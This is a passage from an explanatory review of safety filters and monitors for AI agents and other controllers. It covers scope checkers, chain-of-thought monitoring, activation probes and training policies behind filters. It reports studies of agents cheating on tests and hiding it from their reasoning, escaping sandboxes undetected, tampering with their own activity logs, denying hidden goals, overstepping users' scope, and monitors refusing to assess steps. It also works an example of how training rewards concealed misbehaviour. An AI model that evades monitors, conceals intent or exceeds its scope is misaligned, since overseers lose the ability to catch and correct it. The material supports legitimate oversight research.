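Facts about the world reduced misses only when the checker also had the user's rule. The fact that a job belongs to a colleague doesn't help a checker that lacks the instruction to leave colleagues' jobs alone. Even with the rule, checkers missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they had only the job's identifier, compared with 4% when they also had the tool results.

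The missing rules had caused errors by the agents as well as the checkers. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) similarly found that removing the statement of what the user consented to raised Claude Code's rate of overeager actions from 0% to 17.1%. A gap in the request can therefore make both the policy and the filter fail, and one clear sentence from the user stating the scope can prevent both failures.

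Yang and colleagues took their scope statements from the benchmark's answers, so the statements were complete and correct, but real users will leave things out. Even complete statements did not always decide the outcome, because Codex's checker weighs authorisation against risk. In one run, it approved 16 of 30 actions it had rated poorly authorised but only moderately risky.

A clear request also doesn't help if the command has hidden effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because they were exactly what the user had requested. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database update that also deleted three tables. The paper's own filter blocked both after it received reports of what each command changed in a sandbox. The reports raised the cost of review from $0.017 to $0.019 per task and required no information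 about the policy.

### What written reasoning can reveal

Some dangerous actions look harmless even to a filter that is given what the user wants and what the command does. Suppose a coding agent changes a test to accept a wider range of results. This could be a sensible correction, but if the agent wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't fix the bug and was loosening the test to hide this, the change is deceptive.

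*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for monitoring a model's *chain of thought*, its written reasoning, because overseers can search it for an intent to misbehave. The paper describes the method as imperfect and possibly fragile.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers compared monitors that saw only a policy's actions and final answers with monitors that saw only its chain of thought. They scored each monitor by multiplying the share of bad behaviour it caught by the share of good behaviour it left alone, so random guessing would score 0.25. Monitors had middling scores when they saw only actions and answers and did significantly better when they saw only the chain of thought. Scores also tended to rise when the policy reasoned for longer. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* suggests one reason. In several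 examples, the model's reasoning spelled out the link between a cue in the prompt and the model's conclusion, but its final answer left the link out.

These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that its classifier did worse with more text. The results probably differ because they involve different kinds of danger. An overeager agent is trying to help, so its reasoning contains no bad intent and may contain a plausible justification, but the reasoning of an agent that is cheating or sabotaging its task can reveal what it is doing. The kind of text matters too, because an agent uses its chain of thought to work through the task, whereas the messages that Anthropic removes include explanations written for a reader.

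Giving monitors more text does not reliably help against sabotage either. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* (Arike, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors that read actions, reasoning or both on sabotage tasks. Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that extra information does not always improve detection. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

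Anthropic regards monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary. Monitoring actions may catch a command that breaks a rule even when the model hides its intent, and monitoring reasoning may reveal intent that harmless-looking commands don't show. If separate monitors do this and either can block an action, a persuasive explanation cannot override a block by the monitor that reads only actions.

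### Reasoning is becoming less informative

The value of reading a model's reasoning depends on how much of its thinking appears there. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests frontier models before release, reported in December 2026 that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

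*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives several of the report's figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The report has no data on how often models do this in ordinary use.

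OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the first trend to better pretraining and some architectural changes, and the second to reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text. OpenAI's researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Developers can also make reasoning less informative by penalising a policy for what it writes there.

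AISI also found problems with judging models by their actions, so a decline in written reasoning may not favour blind filters. It asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protections, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

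These percentages leave out the runs in which a model refused to try. Mythos 5.2, which AISI tested in a pre-release version with safeguards switched off, refused in 64% of its runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The 45% counts only attempts in which the model both escaped and avoided detection, so it isn't a miss rate in the usual sense. Part of the increase may therefore come from models getting better at escaping, not from the monitor missing more.

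Reasoning has still exposed some serious misbehaviour. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become significantly harder to monitor and that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity. The agents' reasoning remained transparent during these tampering attempts.

AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. In its sandbox tests, the monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Harmful actions that take few steps and little thought are therefore the most worrying, because they may leave no trace in the reasoning and the commands themselves may look ordinary.

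## Filters that read the policy's internals

A filter may find signs of danger in the computation that produced a policy's commands and written reasoning, even when neither looks suspicious. Control engineers tried using such signs long before developers put filters around coding agents.

### Timing the controller

*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) extended the Simplex architecture after the Stuxnet worm had reprogrammed industrial controllers to run motors outside their safe speeds. In ordinary Simplex, the decision module monitors only the physical plant, so it does not react to an intruder until the plant is close to danger. In the Secure System Simplex Architecture, the module also times the controller's code.

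The controlled system was an inverted pendulum. The control program ran on an ordinary computer, and the decision module and fallback ran on a separate, trusted chip. The program sent the chip a message at the start and end of each calculation, which normally took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds. If a calculation took less than 4.6 or more than 5.7 microseconds, the chip switched to the fallback. The chip also timed the computer's idle periods, so an intruder could not leave the control program unchanged and run other code between calculations.

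This check detected extra code within 5.7 microseconds. A decision module that monitored only the pendulum took 100 milliseconds to react, even when the researchers used full motor power to topple it. Simplex keeps the pendulum upright either way, so the earlier warning matters mainly for harm that nobody included in the failure set. A timing alarm needs no description of that harm, but Mohan and colleagues concede that ordinary Simplex would have let Stuxnet damage the motors unless someone had programmed the decision module to check for damaging speeds.

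Harmless delays also trigger the timing check. The computer's cache sometimes discarded the program's data, which added several hundred processor cycles, and traffic from other devices caused longer, unpredictable delays. The researchers switched off interrupts, another source of noise, during their measurements. The run times of a program with many branches may vary so much that no useful range exists, unless the program also reports which branch it takes. Engineers have to remeasure the timing after an upgrade, whereas the check on the plant stays valid. The plant check also still protects the plant if an intruder imitates the normal timing.

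### How a linear probe works

Timing reveals little about a language model, which performs almost the same operations for every token. Filters read its activations instead, the numbers that each layer of the network produces as the model processes a token. Engineers build a *linear probe* in five steps:

1. **Activations.** They run the model on thousands of example exchanges and record the activations at each token as a list of numbers h.
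2. **Labels.** They mark each exchange as harmful or harmless.
3. **Weights.** Training finds one weight for each activation, and a constant b, so that the score z = w · h + b tends to be high in harmful exchanges and low in harmless ones.
4. **Smoothing.** The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens. If one token scores 8 and the fifteen around it score −2, the average is about −1.4, so a single odd token does not trigger the filter. Sixteen tokens that each score 1 have an average of 1.
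5. **Threshold.** The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the average into an estimated probability of harm, and the filter acts when this exceeds a chosen limit. Engineers can set the limit so that the probe flags, say, one ordinary conversation in 1,000.

The labels describe whole exchanges, but the filter has to judge an answer as the model writes it. If a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same innocent paragraph, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout that paragraph. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) solves this by weighting the error at each token in proportion to exp(z̄/τ), where z̄ is the smoothed score and τ is a constant. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless then count for very little, so it can rate the shared paragraph as harmless with little penalty. A confident false alarm still counts heavily.

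A probe takes very little compute to run. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe on every layer has 46 × 4,096 = 188,416 weights. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe needs so few operations because it uses activations the policy has already computed. This also means that only someone with access to the running model can use a probe.

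### A cheap probe in front of a larger classifier

Anthropic built the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to help with something its developer has forbidden, in this case chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The danger comes from the user, so the policy has no incentive to hide its internal representation of the prompt.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people had attempted jailbreaks. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, fewer than against a very small separate classifier and almost as few as against one made from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions.

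Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone or averaging the scores of two separate classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. Gorbett and colleagues found that probes on two different models share errors about as much as the models' answers do. The findings are compatible because the probe here was paired with a text classifier, not another probe.

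The finished system is a *cascade*, in which the probe reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then decides whether to refuse based on a weighted average of their scores. On a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system refused 0.05%. Some of the refused requests may have been real attacks, so false refusals were at most 0.05% of traffic.

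The table compares this system with its predecessors. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Compute, relative to the oldest | Real requests refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
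| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The probe cascade uses about a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier, although part of that reduction comes from a more efficient version of the larger classifier. It is less clear that the cascade is more robust. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be chance.

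Like auto mode's two stages, the cascade misses any attack that its first stage doesn't pass on. It reduces this risk by passing on about 110 times as many exchanges as it refuses.

### Attacks buried in long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations only on the user's prompt. Detection is hard because harmless security work resembles attacks. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, and tested them on prompts containing up to a million tokens of code.

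The simplest probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request among 900,000 harmless tokens hardly changes the result. The probe the researchers selected instead averages the score over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which received the prompt as text, with instructions to classify it.

| | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
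|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary coding | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Disguised by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

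Looking for the highest score can cause false alarms, since a long prompt offers many chances for a spurious peak. A linear probe that used the peak of a moving average missed only 1.7% of the very long attacks but flagged 13.6% of the harmless long prompts.

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifiers. Its overall error, which weights false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily, was 2.6%, against 2.0% for Flash. Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade in which the probe allows prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either classifier alone, and a cascade could have a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. But the error bars are wide, and Google's improvements did not make the probes much more resistant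 to attackers who adapt to them.

A cascade of this kind sends a case to the larger classifier only when the probe is unsure. If the probe is confidently wrong, the classifier never receives the case, so its independence from the probe doesn't help. Also sending the classifier a random 1% of the cases the probe clears would not stop most of the probe's misses, but it would give a rough estimate of how many there are.

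### Detecting sabotage by the policy itself

With jailbreaks and cyberattack requests, the filter guards against the user. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested probes on agents that were working against the user. They trained the probes on about 153,000 conversations, half of which ended with the assistant contradicting a fact established earlier, such as by misreporting a tool's result. Very few of these conversations resembled the sabotage tests.

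In those tests, some agents had secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task along with the user's task. After each step, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied the answers "No" and "Yes" in turn. "No" was a lie if the agent had been working on the side task. The filter's score was the difference between the probe's readings for the two answers.

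The researchers compared the probes with language models that read the agent's actions and messages but not its reasoning. They measured each monitor's *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random sabotage step higher than a random harmless one, which is 50% for guessing. The best probe scored 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena, two sets of tests, while the best text monitors scored 97.7% and 97.6%. The gaps were small overall but much larger at the low false-alarm rates a filter needs. The next table gives the share of sabotage steps each monitor caught on BashArena when it could flag at most 1% of harmless steps.

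| Agent | Probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 reading actions | Agent's own model reading actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | No usable threshold |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 76% |

On SHADE-Arena, the probes had the higher AUROC for only two of the three largest agents, and GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of Kimi K3's sabotage steps compared with 64.5% for the best probe. Some text monitors also did badly because they refused to assess some steps. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 16% of Qwen's steps on SHADE-Arena, including nearly 5% of the harmless ones. The researchers counted each refusal as an alarm, so Opus could not meet the 1% limit.

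The comparison also gave the probes information that the text monitors lacked. The secret instruction was in the agent's context, so it could influence the activations, but the text monitors did not receive it. An agent with a harmful aim of its own would have no such instruction for a probe to detect.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for a filter that blocks actions. It would cause two false interventions on average in an honest 200-step session, compared with 0.8 for auto mode. A probe like this may therefore be more useful for choosing which steps a larger model should review.

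### Are internals harder to fake than words?

A policy that acts on a fact must represent that fact somewhere, even if it chooses not to mention it. If a coding agent picks a branch because a colleague owns it, the agent's activations must carry information about the owner.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with models that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal, but only one was lying. The transcripts had the same structure, so a text monitor could not tell them apart, but a probe on the models' internals separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. Across eight such models, the AUROC was above 90% for five, just over 80% for two and 63% for one. A simpler method, comparing the probabilities the model assigned to an admission and a denial, did about as well without a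 trained probe.

Activations can also hold the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. In *Legible Failures* (2026), when models named the wrong obligation from a set described in their prompt, probes recovered the right one about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. This is clear evidence of hidden knowledge, but the probes were still wrong in about two-thirds of these cases.

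A probe can find only what the model represents at the time. One of the hidden-goal models had learned to promote a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials, at a 2% false-alarm rate, when its instructions described the user as a business customer, but flagged only 2% of the same denials when they described the user as a free customer. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model did not believe it had the goal when the user was a free customer. A negative result in one context may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model will behave in another.

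A more ordinary limit is that lie detectors miss honest mistakes, such as when the agent wrongly believes that nobody uses a branch. Probes trained to predict the model's own mistakes might help, but Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, found that they worked poorly on medical questions. Their probes on a small Gemma model predicted which answers would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.62, which fell to 0.56 on question sets not used in training.

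A probe on another model can detect some of what a probe on the policy detects. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), a probe on one small model that read other agents' transcripts detected exposure to planted instructions about as well as probes on the agents themselves. A filter built this way needs the policy's transcripts but not its internals. According to the paper, probes can also learn accidental patterns in their training examples instead of the intended danger. A designer should therefore check whether a probe on another model would do as well before concluding that a probe has access to the policy's hidden knowledge.

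### What happens when the model changes

A probe's weights fit the activations of the model it was trained on, and further training can change those activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open-weight models, updated the models and tested the old probes again. Storing the models' weights less precisely, a common way to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes that distinguished unsafe requests from similar-looking safe ones were the most stable.

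The information was usually still in the activations, but it had moved. In one set of tests, Duan repaired all 111 damaged probes without labelled examples by aligning the new activations with the old ones. A company would still need labelled examples to confirm that such a repair had worked. Information can also become harder to read. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes that identified a text's authorship from activations at the text itself worked almost as well after further training. But at the position where the model forms its answer, even probes fitted to the updated model did worse on at least one collection of texts in four of six model families.

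Unlike a sandbox, a probe needs rechecking after every fine-tune, as Duan recommends. A company that switches to a model with a different number of layers or activations has to train a new probe.

### Sharing activations and sharing a base model

A probe and a reviewer made from the policy's base model both depend on the policy, but they fail in different ways, as the example of the agent that deletes a shared branch shows.

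| Situation | Probe on the agent's activations | Copy of the agent in a fresh context |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly believes that nobody else uses the branch | Reads activations that contain the mistake | May repeat the mistake, but can correct it if given the branch's history |
| The agent knows that others use it and deletes it anyway | May detect this knowledge | May detect the danger, but may approve if it shares the agent's aim |
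| The company fine-tunes the agent | May stop working until engineers realign or retrain it | Still works, but its coverage may change |

When the agent misperceives its situation, a probe that reads its activations is more likely to fail along with it than a separate copy of the model is. The designer can give the copy facts that the agent lacked, but can't give them to the probe except through the agent. Giving the agent those facts would help, but mainly by preventing the mistake.

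A linear probe cannot choose to collude with the agent, as a copy of the agent might, because it is only a weighted sum of activations and has no aims. The agent could still defeat the probe by doing harm while its activations looked harmless. None of the policies in these experiments had trained against the probes that monitored them, so the results do not show how well probes would work after such training.

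## Training a policy together with its filter

A policy that trains with its filter in place can adapt to the filter without seeing the filter's code. In robotics this usually helps, because the policy learns to avoid actions that the filter would override. If the filter is a probe or another monitor that makes mistakes, the policy may adapt to those mistakes too.

### Repeated overrides

Suppose a car's policy learned to drive at 20 m/s in a simulator without a filter, and the car is now behind a lorry moving at 15 m/s. When the gap gets too short, the filter brakes. The gap widens, the policy speeds up, and the cycle repeats. Control engineers call this *chattering*. A policy trained with the filter would have encountered this cycle many times during training and could have learned to follow at 15 m/s or change lanes.

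Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the difference on a small drone that flew a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. All the policies flew with a filter, but only some had trained with it. In real flights, the filter-trained policies scored up to 20% higher than policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty for breaking the limits, and their commands changed up to 35% less abruptly. Compared with policies trained with a penalty but no filter, they scored at most 1.5% higher, and their commands were 7% more abrupt. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning about the limits, which a penalty can also teach. But a policy has to break the limits to learn from a penalty. In simulation, even the penalty-trained policies that broke them least did so in 67% of training steps, compared with 0.22% for policies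 trained with the filter.

The effect was larger in *Turning Safety into Competence*, where two four-legged robots tried to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Policies trained through the filter won 76.5% of their simulated matches, compared with 56% for the best of eight alternatives. Four of the alternatives learned safety by other methods and played without a filter, and the other four were the same policies with the filter added after training. Adding the filter raised their share of safe matches by up to 22 percentage points but changed their win rates by no more than seven. In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter cut the strongest alternative's win rate from 68% to 46%.

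The researchers' explanation is that the filter often overrode policies that had never trained with it, because those policies kept proposing unsafe actions in some states. The published scores measure wins and safety but not the number of overrides, so they support this explanation only indirectly.

### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the end

Oh and colleagues prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that training behind a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the performance a policy can eventually reach. They treat the filter as part of the environment. When the policy proposes action a in state s, this *filtered environment* executes φ(s, a), which is either a or the filter's substitute, and gives the reward for the executed action.

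The theorem assumes a perfect filter. If A(s) is the set of actions that are certain to keep the system in the maximal safe set, this filter changes only actions outside A(s), and replaces them with actions from it. The central argument has three steps:

1. Whatever the policy proposes, the filter carries out an action from A(s). Any policy behind the filter is therefore safe, and cannot earn more than the best safe policy.
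2. The best safe policy proposes only actions from A(s), which the filter leaves alone. It therefore earns as much behind the filter as without it.
3. So the highest return in the filtered environment equals the highest return that any safe policy can achieve.

Hsu and colleagues showed that a perfect filter does not reduce the performance of the best safe policy. Oh and colleagues extend this result to learning. The filtered environment has fixed rules, like an ordinary training environment, so an algorithm that converges in such environments also converges in this one, under its usual conditions. If the trained policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together achieve a return within ε of the best safe policy's. The system also stays in the safe set throughout training if every run starts there.

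Permissiveness matters in step 2. A filter that always assumes a wet road satisfies step 1, but it blocks some of what the best driver would do on a dry road. A policy trained with this filter would learn to drive as if the road were always wet. Step 2 does not strictly require the filter to allow every safe action, only the ones that the best safe policy uses. An overcautious filter may therefore have no effect on performance in one task and reduce it greatly in another.

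Oh and colleagues ran their tests on a simulated two-wheeled car with at least 40 sensor readings, far too many for an exact filter, so they built two approximate ones. The first simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback, and accepted the action if the car came safely to a stop. The second used a neural network to estimate the danger. Across five training runs on each of two tasks, the simulating filter allowed no violations in 100,000 steps of driving to a goal among pillars, or in 150,000 steps of circling inside a walled square. The neural filter allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two standard methods that trained without a filter.

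Final scores with both filters matched or exceeded those of the standard methods. In the circling task, policies trained with the simulating filter learned fastest and scored highest, perhaps because an unfiltered car, rewarded for speed, drives into the walls and wastes much of its training. Since neither filter was perfect, these results fit the theorem but do not test it directly.

The theorem is about returns and does not limit overrides. Suppose the best safe action is to hold speed, and the filter changes any request to accelerate into holding speed. A policy that always requests full throttle then gets the same return as one that requests to hold speed, so both are optimal by the theorem's standard.

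### Filter as environment or filter as policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to connect the filter to the learning algorithm. In the *filter-as-environment* arrangement, which Oh and colleagues use, the algorithm must learn the filter's effects from experience. In the *filter-as-policy* arrangement, the filter is the policy's last layer, and the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one. The best achievable return is the same in both.

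The filters in this comparison replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one, so many proposals can lead to the same executed action. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. Suppose the car's filter allows no acceleration above zero. Proposals of 1, 2 and 3 m/s² then all become 0, so the car moves the same way and the policy gets the same reward. If the best action is to brake gently at 1 m/s², a policy that proposes 3 gets no more reward for proposing 2, even though 2 is closer to the best action.

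Many algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of the expected return Q. With the filter as part of the policy, the slope for a proposal u is

dQ/du = (dQ/dv) × (dv/du),

where v is the executed action. In the example, v stays at 0 for every u above 0, so dv/du is zero and learning stops. With the filter as part of the environment, the algorithm trains a network to estimate Q directly from u. A perfect estimate would be just as flat. A real network is rarely exactly flat, and its errors can leave enough slope for the policy to keep improving. If an action has several components, such as steering and acceleration, the slope disappears only in the direction perpendicular to the edge of the safe set.

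Aliasing was more harmful in the filter-as-policy arrangement. With an algorithm that always proposes the same action in a given state, filter-as-environment clearly did better on three of four simulated tasks, and several filter-as-policy runs failed to converge. Filter-as-policy also took about 3.5 to 12 times as long to compute. The two arrangements update the policy identically for some algorithms that choose actions partly at random and estimate the value of states instead of actions.

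A common remedy is to subtract w‖u − v‖² from the reward, where w is the penalty weight. With w = 1, the penalty in the example is 9 for a proposal of 3 m/s² and 4 for a proposal of 2 m/s², which encourages the policy to move towards the safe set. The table gives average results for the filter-as-environment arrangement without a penalty and with w = 2, the largest weight that Markgraf and colleagues tried. Returns closer to zero are better.

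| Task | Overrides per run, no penalty | Overrides per run, penalty | Return, no penalty | Return, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a quadrotor | 194 | 46 | −49 | −43 |
| Managing a building's energy | 17 | 0 | −16 | −21 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 0 | 0 | −12 | −45 |
| Navigating around obstacles | 84 | 97 | −34 | −48 |

The quadrotor's policy still triggered the filter after training through it. The penalty removed most of these overrides and improved the flying. On the pendulum, there were no overrides left to remove, and the penalty only made the policy worse. In the navigation task, the shortest safe route runs close to the obstacles, so a strong penalty works against the task. A penalty a quarter as strong left navigation almost unchanged, with 80 overrides and a return of −33. Results varied widely between runs.

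### Training against a monitor that misses things

With a perfect filter, a policy can avoid the penalty for overrides only by proposing safe actions. If a monitor misses some kinds of misbehaviour, the policy can also avoid the penalty by misbehaving in those ways.

Suppose a coding agent gains 1 from each act of misbehaviour, such as cheating on a test, and loses 5 if a monitor detects it. If the monitor detects a share q of these acts, each is worth 1 − 5q on average. Honest work gains 0, and the monitor raises no false alarms. The last column shows what happens if the monitor instead blocks the acts it detects, so the agent gains nothing from them but receives no penalty.

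| Behaviour | Detection | Average reward, penalty of 5 | Average reward, blocking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | – | 0 | 0 |
| Open misbehaviour | 40% | −1 | 0.6 |
| Concealed misbehaviour | 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Any misbehaviour, perfect monitor | 100% | −4 | 0 |

With the penalty, training favours concealed misbehaviour most, then honest work, then open misbehaviour. This can happen even if the agent has no plan to deceive anyone, because attempts at misbehaviour that happen to be harder to detect get more reward, and training makes them more common. Removing the penalty does not solve the problem, because an agent trained behind a fallible blocking filter then benefits from open misbehaviour too, and still benefits more from concealed misbehaviour.

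A larger penalty has two opposing effects. Raising it from 5 to 10 reduces the value of concealed misbehaviour to 0, no more than honest work. But it also gives any misbehaving agent a stronger incentive to conceal, because lowering detection from 40% to 10% now reduces the expected penalty by 3 instead of 1.5. If detection falls to 5%, misbehaviour is again worth more than honest work.

A fall in alarms can mean that training has reduced misbehaviour or that the agent has learned to conceal it. Suppose the agent misbehaves openly in 100 of 1,000 tasks, which causes 40 alarms. If training cuts misbehaviour to 25 tasks without changing detection, there will be 10 alarms. There will also be 10 if the agent still misbehaves in 100 tasks but conceals it well enough. In the second case, the monitor's coverage has fallen from 40% to 10%. Terrosi and colleagues also found that coverage fell when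 their driving policy improved, but a fall caused by concealment is more worrying.

OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalising a model for bad intentions in its visible reasoning can lead it to hide them and continue to misbehave. The agent in the example may instead become honest, since it gains by moving from open misbehaviour to honest work and may never discover concealment. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) analyses one example by hand, in which the detector responded mostly to whether an answer was true but also relied partly on incidental features, so a person could write an answer that misled it.

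A model can benefit from concealment only if it can control what its reasoning reveals. OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at this. Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with more post-training (training that follows a model's initial training on text) and with longer reasoning. But OpenAI's study of monitorability across the model lifecycle links recent gains in control to reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

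Later work suggests that developers can partly reverse concealment. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, started with a small coding model that had learned to cheat on tests and keep this out of its reasoning, so a monitor caught only 1.4% of its cheating. They then trained the model to write reasoning that made its output easier to predict. This training did not use the monitor, so it gave the model no particular monitor to evade. Afterwards the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, and its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding the model only for longer reasoning brought the detection rate to just 3.9%. The retrained model also solved more problems honestly than the other versions in the comparison, but the monitor still missed most of its cheating.

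### Errors the policy can reach

The robots and the coding agent differ in whether the filter has errors that the policy can reach. A certified filter misses nothing inside its operating domain, because its guarantee holds for any policy, including one trained against it. A learned monitor does miss some unsafe actions, and training can teach the policy to exploit those errors if doing so earns more reward.

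A policy learns to exploit a filter's errors only if doing so also increases its reward. The neural filter in Oh and colleagues' experiments failed to prevent some collisions, but a collision ended the run and prevented further reward, so training did not encourage the policy to exploit those errors. By contrast, a coding agent that cheats without being detected receives full reward.

A certified filter used outside its operating domain is a useful test of this distinction, because it comes with a proof and still makes errors. The simplest simulation in *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a point on a line that has to stay within one unit of the centre, while the reward is highest two units out. The point can accelerate and brake only gradually. One filter in the comparison uses a simplified model that ignores this limit, so its safety argument applies to a system that can brake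 much faster. The researchers trained policies through this filter at two settings and through an exact filter. The table also includes the best possible safe controller, which they calculated.

| Controller | Return | Safe runs, where safety was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller | −219.4 | 100% |
| Policy trained through the exact filter | −219.4 | 100% |
| Policy trained through the simplified filter, cautious setting | −241.4 | 99.95% |
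| Policy trained through the simplified filter, lenient setting | −187.5 | 0% |

With the exact filter, the policy did as well as the best safe controller, as the theorem predicts. With the lenient simplified filter, it scored higher than any safe controller could and left the safe region every time. It was rewarded only for going where the filter was supposed to stop it. The result shows that a filter whose assumptions are false can fail completely under ordinary training. It does not show that training taught the policy to seek out the flaw, since any policy with that reward would head for the edge of the safe region. When Zhang and colleagues used a good learned filter on a simulated car, training through the filter clearly helped. The average return was 19.2, compared with 9.0 for a policy that had not trained through it, and every run was safe.

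A policy can also come to depend on its filter without exploiting any error. Suppose the car trains only on dry roads, behind a filter that assumes dry roads. The quickest safe way to approach a stationary lorry is to hold 20 m/s and let the filter brake at about 26 metres. On the wet road from the earlier examples, the car would then crash at about 14 m/s, whereas a policy that had learned to brake for itself at 45 metres would crash at about 6 m/s. A penalty for overrides would hardly help, because the policy could avoid it by braking at 28 metres, and the car would still crash at about 13 m/s. The car has to train on wet roads too, with a penalty for crashing. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' simulations, all the policies broke the limits once the filter was removed, including those that had trained with it.

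The boundary of a filter's domain is not always clear. The drone's filter assumes a limit on the error in its model of the drone's motion. For the real flights, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set this limit at 0.0515, three standard deviations above the average error, although the largest error they had measured was 0.1267. They treated the larger errors as outliers, and a filter that allowed for them would have been far more restrictive. But the proof does not cover moments when the error exceeds the limit, and a policy trained on the real drone could learn to cause them if doing so raised its score.

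### Keeping a monitor out of training

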